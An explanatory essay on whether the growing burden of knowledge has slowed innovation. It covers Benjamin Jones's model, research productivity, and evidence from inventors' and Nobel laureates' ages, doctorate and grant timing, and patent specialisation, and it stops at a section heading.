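# Has the growing burden of knowledge slowed science-based innovation?

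## What would count as innovation slowing down?

The burden of knowledge is how much a person must learn to reach a field's most advanced knowledge, or frontier, and start making new contributions. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2005) argued that this burden has probably grown as science and technology have advanced, because researchers must learn existing knowledge before they can build on it. They then have to spend longer learning or specialize more narrowly, and either choice may reduce what each of them can contribute.

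The more familiar belief is that innovation keeps getting faster. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of a commission created by the US Congress in 1964 and chaired by Howard Bowen, cited Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations. In that study, the average time from technical discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 24 between the wars and 14 after 1945. Alvin Toffler brought Lynn's result to a wide audience in *Future Shock* (1970), where he called long delays between idea and application "almost unthinkable".

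A shorter wait and a larger research effort should together produce faster growth. The research effort did grow. US spending on research and development (R&D) rose from $5.2 billion in 1953 to an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Conor Gowder of the non-profit SSTI finds that spending in 2024 was almost 18 times as high as in 1955, after adjusting for inflation.

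The faster productivity growth that the 1966 commission saw did not last. The commission thought the shrinking lags fitted the productivity figures of its day, which showed output per hour outside farming growing 2 percent a year before the war and 2.5 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. A similar measure, calculated with somewhat different methods, grew 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was hardly different, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

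### Four meanings of slowing

"Slowing" can mean at least four things. A field may produce fewer advances per year. It may make less progress per unit of research. Its researchers may start producing original work later in life. The innovation lag, which is the calendar time from a discovery or invention to a working or marketed product, may lengthen.

A small invented case shows how these can come apart. Suppose that research on adhesives looked like this in two years a generation apart:

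| | 1990 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at work | 100 | 200 |
| Advances per year | 10 | 10 |
| Advances per researcher per year | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Age at first advance | 25 | 30 |
| Years from advance to product | 12 | 8 |

Four accurate measures give different answers to whether adhesives research has slowed. The field produces 10 new adhesives a year, the same as in 1990, but companies get half as many from each researcher they employ. Students entering the field can expect to wait five years longer than before to contribute anything, while furniture makers get each new glue four years sooner. If the field had hired 300 people instead of 200, at the same 0.05 advances each, it would even be producing 15 advances a year, 50% more than in 1990.

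In this example, most of the fall in a researcher's lifetime output comes from the lower yearly rate. If everyone retires at 65, starting later shortens a career from 40 years to 35. At the old rate of 0.10 advances a year, that alone would reduce the lifetime total from 4 advances to 3.5, but the actual total is 1.75. A later start therefore matters partly because it may be a sign that there is more to learn, which may also be reducing what researchers achieve once they have started.

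The length of the innovation lag depends heavily on when it is measured from. Lynn divided the lag into an incubation period, which ended when commercial development began, and the development itself. Incubation fell from 30 years to 9, while development went from 7 years to 8 and then to 5. Incubation accounted for 21 of the 23 years saved, which suggests that firms got much quicker at spotting a use for a discovery but only a little quicker at commercial development.

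The sample is also very small given how heavily later writers relied on it, with twenty innovations spread over three periods, or about seven in each. Lynn's consumer products took 20 years on average and the industrial ones 34, so a few more consumer products in the last period would have shortened its average even if nothing else had changed. The sample also includes only successful products, so it leaves out discoveries that are still waiting for a use. The commission warned that "no small number of case studies can be conclusive", but Toffler left this out of his retelling.

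### Growth, effort and research productivity

Economists have mostly worked on progress per unit of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting (the Jones here is Charles Jones, a different economist):

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the research effort behind it. If sustaining growth of 2 percent a year once took 100 researchers and now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

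The growth rate in that definition is a percentage, so research productivity can fall even when yearly gains stay the same. If a laboratory of fixed size makes a glue that holds 100 kilograms and raises that limit by 2 kilograms every year, growth is 2 percent at first. Once the glue holds 200 kilograms, the same gain is only 1 percent, and research productivity has halved. It is debatable whether this decline would matter to a customer. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, and they remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

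Research effort also needs a definition. Counting researchers leaves out equipment, and counting dollars treats a pay rise as extra research. The usual compromise is to divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives a number of "effective researchers". Ten million dollars buys 100 effective researchers when skilled workers earn $100,000, and 50 when they earn $200,000. By this measure, Bloom and colleagues find that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s.

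The rise is much smaller relative to the size of the economy. Gowder calculates that R&D rose from 1.33 percent of US gross domestic product in 1953 to 3.39 percent in 2024, mostly before 1965. Since 1964 the share has risen by only 22 percent. The right comparison depends on whether a larger economy needs more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. In the growth models that Bloom and colleagues test, the absolute number of researchers matters, because an idea can serve a large economy as well as a small one. Other economists have answered that a larger economy also has more products to improve, so its researchers are spread more thinly. To address that objection, Bloom and colleagues spend most of their paper on single industries and firms.

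The usual measure of progress for the economy as a whole is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by the quantity of labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of the two inputs combined. In 2025, output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6 percent and inputs grew 1.7 percent, so TFP grew 0.8 percent after rounding. TFP growth in that sector averaged 1.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent from 2019 to 2025.

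TFP is a residual, though, and new technology is only one part of it. The bureau also lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. Moses Abramovitz called this residual a "measure of our ignorance", according to BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System 1880-1990*. Flat TFP growth is decent evidence that the combined economic effect of new ideas has not accelerated, but it is a poor guide to how many ideas there were, because a decline elsewhere in the residual could offset a rise in invention.

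Falling research productivity also does not mean that growth must stop. *Draft for comment*, an essay that explains the Bloom paper to readers outside academic economics, accepts that ideas get harder to find, but its main point is that this alone does not imply stagnation. If research productivity falls by 5 percent a year and the number of researchers rises by a little over 5 percent a year, growth stays constant. Countries have kept adding researchers, who rose from 0.8 percent of employment in the average OECD member country in 2015 to 1.1 percent in 2024 (OECD, 2026). That share cannot rise forever, but at roughly one worker in ninety it is still far from any arithmetical limit.

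### Two reasons why research might get harder

The burden of knowledge is one possible reason for falling research productivity. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, gives the example of a chemist who had earned a doctorate thirty-five years earlier. The oral examination required a fair grasp of all of organic chemistry, or at least some familiarity with its major issues and experiments. The chemist now thinks a candidate would be foolish to attempt that because the subject has grown so large. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how students, who still start from nothing, have more to learn before they reach the frontier.

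The burden of knowledge does not have to grow, because new knowledge sometimes replaces or simplifies the old. Chemistry students, for example, no longer have to master the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. In Jones's formal model, the burden can rise or fall as technology improves.

The rival explanation, called fishing out, is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, and the ones that remain are harder for anyone to find, however well trained. Suppose that graduates could absorb everything known in their field overnight. If the burden of knowledge were the whole problem, research productivity would recover, because they could start young and work across the entire field. Under fishing out, they would reach the frontier at once but find it just as hard to get beyond it.

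The growing burden of knowledge and fishing out both reduce what a unit of research yields, so economists cannot tell which is at work from a fall in research productivity alone. Evidence about researchers' careers and how they work is more likely to distinguish the two. A heavier burden should lead researchers to start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, whereas fishing out gives them no obvious reason to specialise more.

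### What a patent, a citation and an author list can reveal

Nobody can count ideas directly. The 1966 commission found no direct way to measure technological change by the number of significant innovations, so it used output per hour instead. Economists today rely largely on patents and journal articles, because there are millions of them and they record names and dates.

A patent lists its inventors, its application date, its technical field and the earlier documents it cites. Researchers can link patents that bear the same name to follow an inventor's career and see how often that person changes field. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones had to collect the ages of 55,000 inventors separately to work out how old they were at their first patent. A first patent may not be an inventor's first idea, because some inventors have earlier ideas that they published, kept secret or never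 wrote down. Patents also don't show whether an invention was any good or whether anybody ever sold it. Counts of patents per researcher are even less reliable, because firms' patenting habits change and a fall in the count may reflect a change in legal strategy.

A citation shows that a later document refers to an earlier one. The later work may have built on the earlier one, or its author may have cited it out of courtesy or to criticize it. In a patent, the examiner may have added a citation to something the inventor had never read. Citation practices also change over time, so a difference between citations in 1960 and 2010 may have little to do with the research itself.

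An author list shows how large a team was but not why. In Jones's account of the invention of the microprocessor, Ted Hoff had the initial idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor. Neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and the project lagged until Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person who did know, took the next step. This is the burden of knowledge as Jones describes it, with people of limited range needing each other. But three names on a document could also mean that the work was urgent and the firm put more people on it, or that a laboratory head signs everything. Authorship customs also matter, since a technician who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements may now be listed as an author.

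### Which evidence bears on acceleration

Most research on the burden of knowledge is about how old researchers are, how many work together, how narrowly they specialise and how much they cost. Only some of it measures the innovation lag. The studies therefore differ in how strongly they count against the belief that innovation is accelerating, and much of the argument about that belief comes from treating evidence about one kind of slowing as if it settled whether another kind is happening.

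Falling research productivity alongside flat TFP growth is strong evidence that a growing research effort is not speeding up the economy. Products could still be reaching the market sooner, as in the adhesives example. Later starts and larger teams are weaker evidence, because a field with both could still produce more advances every year by hiring enough people. Contradicting Lynn's result directly would require dating both the discovery and the product for a representative sample of cases, which is much more work than counting the names on a patent.

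## How could accumulated knowledge make innovation harder?

Benjamin Jones built a mathematical model of the consequences of a growing burden of knowledge and published the final version in 2009. Everyone in the model chooses a career at birth. Production workers need no education and earn a wage. Innovators first pay for an education and then live on royalties from their ideas, each of which makes the whole economy a little more productive.

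Innovators also choose a field, such as aeroplanes or drugs, and how much of it to learn. Jones pictures the knowledge underneath a field as a circle with a circumference of 1. The circle for aeroplanes would take in fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Each innovator learns one arc of the circle, and the length of that arc, b, is the breadth of that person's expertise. The depth of knowledge, D, is the total amount there is to learn in the field, so someone who covers half of a field with a depth of 4 learns 2 units of knowledge. This education has a price:

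cost of education = (b × D)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost rises. If ε is 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

The parameter δ (delta) sets how fast depth changes as the economy becomes more productive. If δ is 1, depth doubles whenever productivity doubles. If δ is 0.5, productivity has to quadruple before depth doubles, and if δ is 0, depth never changes.

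Breadth is worth acquiring because people with broader expertise have more ideas. Jones reasons that they have more facts, theories and methods to combine. The size of this effect is β (beta). When β is 1, an innovator with twice the breadth has ideas twice as often.

Carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle, so an innovator who covers only part of it needs colleagues. If each person covers a fraction b of the circle, a team has 1/b members, rounded up. People who each cover 0.3 of the circle, for example, work in teams of four.

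### Learning more and covering less

Innovators broaden their expertise until a little more breadth would cost as much as it earns. Suppose that β is 1 and ε is 2, so that covering 1 percent more of the circle raises royalties by 1 percent and the cost of education by about 2 percent. The added royalties equal the added cost when education costs half of what the royalties are worth over a lifetime. This fraction, β/ε, is the same for every innovator in every generation, so spending on education rises exactly as fast as income does.

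An example shows what this extra education buys. Suppose that aeroplane designers spend 4 on their education, which gets them 2 units of knowledge when ε is 2. The field has a depth of 4, so each designer covers half of it and they work in pairs. Productivity then quadruples over several generations, and incomes and spending on education quadruple with it. The new designers spend 16, which gets them 4 units. How much of the field that covers depends on δ:

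| δ | New depth of the field | Share one designer covers | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | All of it | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | Half | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | A quarter | 4 |

The new designers know twice as much as their predecessors in all three rows, but their expertise is narrower only in the last. Expertise narrows when δ exceeds 1/ε, which is 0.5 here. Below that value, the field may still be getting deeper, but people can get enough extra education to keep up.

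Jones points out in a 2004 draft of the paper that innovators in the model would get more education even if there were no more to learn than before, because it pays better. Longer training alone is therefore weak evidence for a growing burden of knowledge.

The model's least obvious prediction is that people spend equally long in education whichever field they enter, even if one field has more to learn. This is because of crowding. Innovators in the same specialty partly duplicate each other's work, so each of them has fewer new ideas when there are many of them. If drug research takes more learning than aeroplane design, fewer people go into it, and those who do face less competition. People keep choosing the better-paid field until both fields pay the same over a lifetime. Since education takes a fixed fraction of income, people in both fields then get the same amount of education.

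The difference in depth then affects only breadth and team size. If aeroplanes have a depth of 4 and drugs have a depth of 10, for example, aeroplane designers and drug researchers both learn 2 units. The designers each cover half of their field and work in pairs, while the drug researchers each cover a fifth of theirs and work in teams of five. People in a field with unusually good opportunities don't train for longer either, because newcomers enter the field until its pay falls back to the level in other fields.

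In Jones's patent records, inventors start at nearly the same age in very different fields and work in larger teams where knowledge is deeper. Both patterns fit Jones's model, but how strongly they support it is hard to judge. The 2004 draft presents them as predictions that Jones then tested, while the final version begins with the patterns and offers the model as an explanation. Explaining patterns that are already known is usually easier than predicting them.

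### From careers to economic growth

The model also has a formula for the growth of productivity, g:

g = (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)) × population growth

The letters stand for the following:

- σ (sigma) is the strength of crowding, between 0 and 1. At 0, innovators never duplicate each other's work.
- χ (chi) is the effect of existing technology on how often innovators have ideas. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, and negative if fishing out makes them harder to find.
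- β is the effect of breadth on how often innovators have ideas.
- δ is how fast the depth of knowledge grows as productivity grows.
- ε is how steeply the cost of education rises with the amount learned.

The formula comes from adding up what all the innovators contribute. For productivity to keep growing at a constant rate g, their combined yearly contribution must also grow at rate g. The number of innovators grows with the population, at rate n. Better technology adds χg to the growth rate of each innovator's contribution, while crowding subtracts σn and narrower expertise subtracts β(δ − 1/ε)g. So g = n + χg − σn − β(δ − 1/ε)g, and collecting the terms in g gives the formula.

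Take σ = 0, χ = 0.5, β = 1 and ε = 2. If δ is 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 0.5 and productivity grows twice as fast as the population. If δ is 1, the bottom is 1 and productivity grows only as fast as the population. With a population growing 1 percent a year, productivity would quadruple in about 70 years in the first case and double in the second. (Jones requires some crowding, so σ should strictly be above 0. Setting it at 0.5 would halve both growth rates.)

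In the model, population growth supplies more innovators and more users for each idea. The number of innovators therefore rises every year, but the growth rate stays constant. This reproduces the puzzle in the American data, where research effort has grown enormously but productivity growth has not increased.

If the population stops growing, productivity eventually stops growing too, unless the bottom of the fraction is exactly zero. In that case, a fixed number of innovators can sustain growth. In the example, this requires χ to be 1 when δ is 0.5, and 1.5 when δ is 1. New opportunities can therefore outweigh a heavier burden in principle, but only if past discoveries are correspondingly more useful to later innovators. Jones doubts that this case is realistic, because even slight population growth would make productivity growth explode.

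### Why growth data cannot separate the burden from fishing out

Fishing out lowers χ and a growing burden raises δ. Both make the bottom of the fraction larger, so either can produce the same growth rate. The table keeps the other numbers from the example and assumes that the population grows 1 percent a year:

| χ | δ | Productivity growth per year | Breadth of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | Constant |
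| 0.5 | 1 | 1% | Shrinks 0.5% a year |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% | Constant |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67% | Shrinks 0.67% a year |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67% | Constant |

The last two rows have the same growth rate, but the cause is a heavy burden of knowledge in one and fishing out in the other. An economist who saw only the growth rates could not tell the two causes apart.

Research productivity wouldn't distinguish the two causes either. With constant growth and 1 percent more innovators every year, it falls by about 1 percent a year in every row, including the first, where expertise isn't narrowing. Education also rises in every row, because incomes rise, so only the last column can distinguish the two causes.

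Jones accepts that this result could mean either that the burden is the real cause of what other economists have described as fishing out, or that fishing out also happens and the burden slows growth further.

Growth in the number of researchers is another possible cause. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) describes a model in which researchers spend some of their actions advancing the frontier and the rest catching up with what others have found. When information is plentiful, a larger community spends more of its actions catching up, and the speed of progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. Four times as many people make progress twice as fast, so each contributes half as much. In this model, output per researcher falls because the community is larger, not because there is a deeper field to learn or fewer easy ideas are left.

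### What the model leaves out

In the model, ideas go into use as soon as innovators have them, so the model gives no reason to expect the wait between a discovery and a product to change.

The model also assumes that four specialists carry out an idea as quickly and cheaply as one generalist could, that nobody has to find or manage them, and that helping a colleague takes no time away from their own ideas. Narrow expertise therefore does harm only because narrower people have fewer ideas, and β sets the size of that effect. Real teams have meetings and misunderstandings, so the model probably understates the harm here. But specialists in the model gain only a cheaper education from narrowness, while real specialists may also get better at their specialty through practice. If β were close to zero, narrowing would hardly slow growth. Jones uses patent records to show that inventors are specialising,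 but those records don't show how large β is.

In the model, education costs money but takes no time, so nobody starts work later. Jones reports that a more complicated version, in which education takes time, makes the same predictions about careers. That version also slows growth in a second way, because longer training leaves fewer years for research.

### Does knowledge get easier to learn as it accumulates?

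Isaac Newton wrote of seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones replies that "one must first climb up their backs". But later generations may not have to learn everything that earlier ones did. A textbook can explain in a few pages what took decades to discover, and a better theory can replace many separate results. Tools also let people use knowledge they never learn. A biologist can run a statistical test without being able to prove the theorem behind it, and AI may let people do this much more.

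*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) argues that scientists have been compressing knowledge on a large scale. It suggests that this compression, together with digital infrastructure, may let small teams combine ideas from several fields without a specialist in each.

This objection is compatible with Jones's model. Jones notes that the burden might shrink if a scientific revolution simplifies a field or if teaching improves. The disagreement is about how much knowledge gets compressed and whether that compression continues.

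A one-time improvement doesn't change the long-run growth rate, because the formula contains δ, the rate at which knowledge deepens, not the depth itself. Suppose δ is 1 in the earlier example, so breadth shrinks 0.5 percent a year. A set of textbooks that halved the depth of every field would double everyone's breadth, but continued narrowing would cancel the gain within about 140 years. Offsetting the narrowing permanently would require continual improvements.

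For the objection to hold, they would only have to keep δ at or below 1/ε, not stop knowledge from deepening altogether. In the example, this allows depth to grow half as fast as productivity.

Not every new theory or tool reduces how much people have to learn, however. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, so relativity gave them more to learn. People can use a tool without learning how it works only until they need to change it, and people at the frontier need to do that more often than most.

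The development of quantum mechanics in the early twentieth century is probably the best historical test, because it made some classical physics less necessary for new work. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examinations at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Two years later he produced one of the founding theories of quantum mechanics.

*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) looked for signs that this was typical. It compared the average age of the work cited by each year's 100 most-cited physics papers with that for papers in other sciences. Physicists shifted towards citing more recent work, most strongly around 1935. Individual physicists also made this shift mid-career, so newcomers were not the only cause. In the same period, future Nobel laureates in physics were finishing their doctorates and doing their prize-winning work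 unusually young. Bruce Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that the citations suggest older physicists' fuller knowledge of earlier work gave them no advantage.

This is decent evidence, but not proof, that a revolution can lighten the burden. Theoretical work also became more common in physics at the time, and theorists tend to make their great contributions about four years earlier than experimenters. Jones and Weinberg still find the shift towards youth within each group, but they do not claim to have identified the cause. The citation evidence is also weaker if physics was growing faster than other sciences, since more of the papers physicists could cite would have been recent.

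The relief was also temporary. Physicists later went back to citing older work, and early doctorates and early prize-winning discoveries became rare. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable episode during the century. Compression on that scale seems uncommon. Smaller improvements in textbooks and tools could be continuous, but they would be much harder to see in such data.

If better textbooks, theories and tools were keeping the frontier of knowledge within reach, longer training should produce researchers who know more of their field. Jones argues that longer training combined with narrower expertise is hard to explain unless the frontier is moving away. Patent records from the late twentieth century show inventors starting later and changing field less often, which suggests that these improvements were not keeping up with the growth of knowledge.

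## Do inventors and scientists start later than they used to?

Jones found inventors' ages on AnyBirthday.com, a public website that listed birth dates for 135 million Americans, probably drawn largely from driving-licence records. Jones searched by name and zip code for 224,152 US inventors who had given a zip code on a patent between 1975 and 1999, and got exactly one match for 56,281 of them.

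Among the matched inventors who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade between 1985 and 1999. It rose in 29 of 36 technical fields, but the rise is statistically significant in only 12, partly because many fields have few inventors in the sample. The gaps between an inventor's successive patents are short and did not lengthen, which suggests that people aren't taking longer to invent something once they have finished learning.

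### What the age window hides

Jones limited the ages because the records that name inventors begin in 1975. A 50-year-old who first appears in 1976 may have been patenting for decades. Someone who first appears in 1985 at age 35 was 25 when the records began, so the records would probably include any earlier patent. These limits leave 6,541 inventors, with an average age of 31.

The window also excludes everyone who first patents at 36 or later. If inventors in some field started five years later, many would drop out of the sample instead of raising its average. The real delay could therefore be larger than 0.66 years per decade.

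Part of the rise may come from the baby boom. In 1985 the United States had more 25-year-olds than 35-year-olds, and by 1999 it had more 35-year-olds. If people of every age in the window were equally likely to file a first patent, US birth numbers alone would raise the average age at first patent by about a quarter of a year per decade. But the baby boom should have raised the average by about as much in a window from 35 to 45, and Jones found no rise in windows that start at 35.

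The window matters even more for Jones's comparison of fields, which uses only first patents between the ages of 23 and 33. In 31 of the 36 fields, the average age was between 29 and 30, and furniture makers started at nearly the same age as inventors of nuclear and X-ray equipment. This fits Jones's model, in which people in deeper fields narrow their expertise instead of training longer. But an even spread of first patents across the window would give an average of 28 in any field. A field where most inventors started at 40 could still have an average near 29 or 30, because only its youngest starters would count. Jones gets similar results with other windows, but any narrow window has this problem.

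The matched inventors are not a random sample either. They make up only 7.5 percent of US inventors, and almost every patent that lists a zip code is one the inventor had not yet signed over to an employer. The sample therefore mostly misses people who worked only in corporate laboratories. This is less serious than it sounds, because the matched inventors signed over most of their other patents, much as American inventors in general do. The rise in age also barely changes when Jones controls for who owns the patent, the technical field and the size of the team.

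### A later start or an older population?

The data on first patents cover only fifteen years, but *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) covers the whole twentieth century. It records the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work. It does the same for 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology, such as Frank Whittle, who invented a jet engine. The average age at great achievement rose by about six years per century among the laureates and five among the inventors. Allowing for changes in the mix of fields and countries of birth increases both figures to about eight years.

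An older population could produce this result without anyone starting later. Suppose a country has 80 researchers aged 30 and 20 aged 50, all equally likely to make a great discovery. The average age at discovery is 34. If the country later has 50 researchers of each age, the average rises to 40.

Jones separates the two effects by treating the age of a discoverer as the outcome of a weighted lottery:

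chance that a discovery comes from age *a* = (population share of age *a* × potential at age *a*) / (sum of the same product over all ages)

"Potential" means how likely a person of that age is to make a great discovery, relative to people of other ages. Jones takes the population shares from the US census, so he restricts the main analysis to 294 discoverers born in the United States. He models the potential at each age as the product of two S-shaped curves. One rises as people finish training and begin original work, and the other falls towards the end of the career. Jones lets both curves move over the century and finds the positions that best fit the discoverers' actual ages.

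In the best fit, the average career starts at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000. The peak moves from about 30 to nearly 40, but the late-career decline hardly changes, so people did not make up for the lost early years by staying productive longer. On their own, the changes in potential would have raised the average age of achievement by about five years, and the ageing population by about three. The later start therefore accounts for roughly 60 percent of the rise.

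The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The margin of error on the eight-year delay runs from about one year to fourteen, and a more flexible version of the curves gives about six years. Jones also infers career starts from how rarely young people make great discoveries, rather than observing them, so a long wait for a laboratory would look the same as a long education.

### What happened to students caught by the world wars

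If age alone determines when people make great discoveries, interrupting their education should not delay those discoveries. Jones tests this with future laureates who had finished their first degree but not their graduate degree when a world war broke out. They were at this stage when war began because of when they were born, so they should resemble people who reached it in peacetime.

Both world wars delayed doctorates by about two years, which suggests that students had to make up the lost training afterwards. The 66 laureates affected by the Second World War also did their prize-winning work two to three years later than others. The estimated delay for the First World War is only about four months, but it is based on ten people and has a margin of error of more than five years either way.

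This is fairly good evidence that training has to come before discovery. But the war also closed laboratories and took people into military work, and either could have delayed discoveries directly. A comparison with scientists who had just completed their doctorates in 1939 would help separate these effects from the interruption to training. The test also cannot show that later generations had more to learn.

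### When the young took the lead

Jones and Weinberg followed 525 laureates in three sciences and found that the average age at prize-winning work rose in all of them:

| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

About a fifth of the early prize-winning work came from people under 30. By the end of the century, almost none did.

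The age at which physicists did their prize-winning work fell before it rose. The share done by age 30 climbed to a peak of 31 percent in 1923. The share done by age 40 peaked at 78 percent in 1934, then fell to 19 percent by 2000. Both peaks came in the period when quantum mechanics seems to have lightened the burden of knowledge. Longer lives and better health cannot explain this pattern, since they would have affected chemists too.

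The lengthening wait for the Nobel Prize makes the recent figures harder to interpret. According to *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership*, the average wait grew from 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s. The 2025 physics prize, for example, rewarded experiments from 1984 and 1985. Because the committees do not normally honour the dead, long waits favour people who were young when they did the work, which would hide some of the rise in age. But the sample ends with the prizes of 2008, so it omits anyone who did great work in the 1990s and was still waiting. Many of those people may have been young, which would make the averages after 1985 too high. New prizes are also a poor guide to the age at which scientists do their best work today.

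Longer doctorates seem to explain only part of the rise. Laureates' average age at their highest degree rose by about four years per century, which is half the eight-year delay in starting that Jones estimates. Jones and Weinberg find that laureates who finished their degree a year later did their prize-winning work only 0.3 years later on average. At that rate, four more years of education would delay the work by little more than a year. The Second World War figures imply a much larger effect, since a two-year delay to the doctorate was followed by a delay of at least two years in the achievement. Neither estimate is precise enough to determine how much of the rise comes from formal education.

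### How patenting changes over a career

How much a late start reduces an inventor's output depends on when inventors are most productive. Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021), in *Invention and the Life Course*, matched about 1.5 million US inventors to ages from online directories. They compared each inventor's patenting at different ages so that differences between prolific and occasional inventors would not distort the pattern. Patents per year rise through the early career, peak in the early 40s for both women and men, and then decline.

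An inventor who starts at 31 instead of 29 therefore loses two of the less productive years. If the peak stays at the same age, the inventor misses out on fewer patents than if the two years were lost in mid-career. If a late start also delays the peak, more of the productive years may fall in old age or retirement. By Jones's estimates, the peak for great achievements seems to have moved later. But Kaltenberg and colleagues fit a single curve to four decades of patents, so we can't tell from their result whether the peak for ordinary inventors has moved too.

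The kind of patent inventors produce also changes with age. Older inventors cite more earlier patents and draw on a wider range of technical fields, which Kaltenberg and colleagues link to experience. Their patents receive fewer citations, make fewer legal claims and score lower on disruptiveness. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) find a similar decline in scientific papers, though it is smaller among scientists who move between fields. A later start could therefore reduce the number of influential inventions more than the number of patents.

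### Recent doctorates and first grants

The studies of first patents and great achievements provide little evidence about the past two decades. More recent figures suggest that the starting age has stopped rising, at least in the United States.

The median time from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate in science and engineering rose from 7.3 years in 1974 to 9.3 in 1994, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. It then fell to 8.0 by 2014 and was the same in 2024. Some of the fall comes from students taking less time off between degrees, but the time from starting graduate school to the doctorate also fell, from 7.7 years in 1994 to 6.8 in 2024.

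New doctorate recipients are also younger. Hoffer and Welch report a median age of 33.3 across all fields in 2003. By 2022, the average was 31.7 for women and 31.2 for men, according to WIA Report's *The Gender Gap in the Time It Takes to Earn a Doctoral Degree* (2024). The real fall was probably larger than this comparison of a median with averages suggests, because a few people finish very late, which normally puts the average above the median.

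The age at which researchers win their first major grant has also risen. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US government funder of medical research. Researchers with PhDs won their first NIH grant as head of a project at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*. Projections at the time were that the age of new grant-holders would reach 48 or even 54 by 2016.

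The average age at which PhDs receive their first R01-equivalent grant from NIH has almost stopped rising. It rose by more than seven years over three and a half decades, then by less than half a year over the next two decades. In 2025 it was 42.1, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026). For all first-time recipients, the average was 42.6 in 2007 (NIH, 2008) and 43.1 in 2025. Special grants for early-career researchers hold these averages down, but the median age at a first ordinary R01 has also stayed at 43 since 2021.

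The plateau is hard to reconcile with the idea that a growing burden of knowledge keeps delaying careers. Researchers may have responded to the burden by specialising more rather than starting later. Some training may also have moved from the doctorate into postdoctoral posts, which became more common in the life sciences from the 1960s onwards. But the move to postdoctoral training should still raise the age at which researchers get their first major grant, and that age has hardly changed since 2004.

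### Waiting, credentials or learning

Even the earlier rise in age at first grant is poor evidence that people had more to learn. A researcher normally needs a permanent post before applying for an R01, and these posts became harder to get. The average age of newly appointed professors in US medical schools rose from 34–36, depending on their degree, in 1980 to 37.5–40 in 2004. From 1994, US universities could no longer make professors retire at a fixed age, which left fewer openings for newcomers. Postdoctoral researchers do original research while they wait for a permanent post, so a long wait delays their independence more than their first contribution.

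The current shortage of grants may show how much such queues matter. The number of people winning their first R01 or equivalent fell from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025, partly because NIH paid for more projects in full at the outset. NIH (2026) also describes hiring as increasingly competitive. The median age of first-time winners did not rise in 2025, but longer queues would take time to raise it. If it rises over the next few years, the shortage of grants will be a more likely cause than a sudden increase in what scientists have to learn.

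Delays in getting academic posts and grants are a less convincing explanation for the rise in inventors' age at first patent. An inventor can file a patent without a professorship or a grant, and Jones finds the same rise whether companies, governments or individuals own the patents. Laureates in economics also did their prize-winning work at older ages as the century went on, although they had little need for large grants.

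Rising credential requirements are harder to dismiss as an explanation. If companies began to require a doctorate for research jobs that once required only a bachelor's degree, inventors would start later even if the jobs required no more knowledge than before. Over the twentieth century, electrical engineering changed from a field where people usually stopped at a bachelor's degree to one where doctorates are common. Employers may have raised their requirements because the work had become more demanding, or because more applicants had doctorates. Data on age at first patent cannot distinguish these explanations, but data on the breadth of inventors' expertise might, since a stricter entry requirement gives people no obvious reason to work in a narrower field once they are hired.

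## Have teams grown and specialists narrowed?

Jones gauges how broad inventors' expertise is by measuring how often they change fields, which should be harder for someone with narrow expertise. The US patent office sorts patents into 414 classes, so an inventor who patents a pump and then a lock has moved from one class to another.

Jones looks only at inventors who work alone, because the patent office classifies patents rather than inventors. If a chemist and an electrical engineer patent a battery together and then a sensor, the class changes even though both may have stayed within their own specialty. Solo inventors have no partner to supply missing knowledge, so a change of class is better evidence that they have changed fields.

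A solo inventor's next patent was in a different class slightly more than half the time. That share fell by about 3 percentage points per decade, or roughly 6 percent of its average level. It fell in 34 of 36 technical fields, but the decline was statistically significant in only 20. Jones finds a similar percentage decline with much broader categories, so the result doesn't depend on how finely the patent office divides its classes.

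### Correcting for the end of the records

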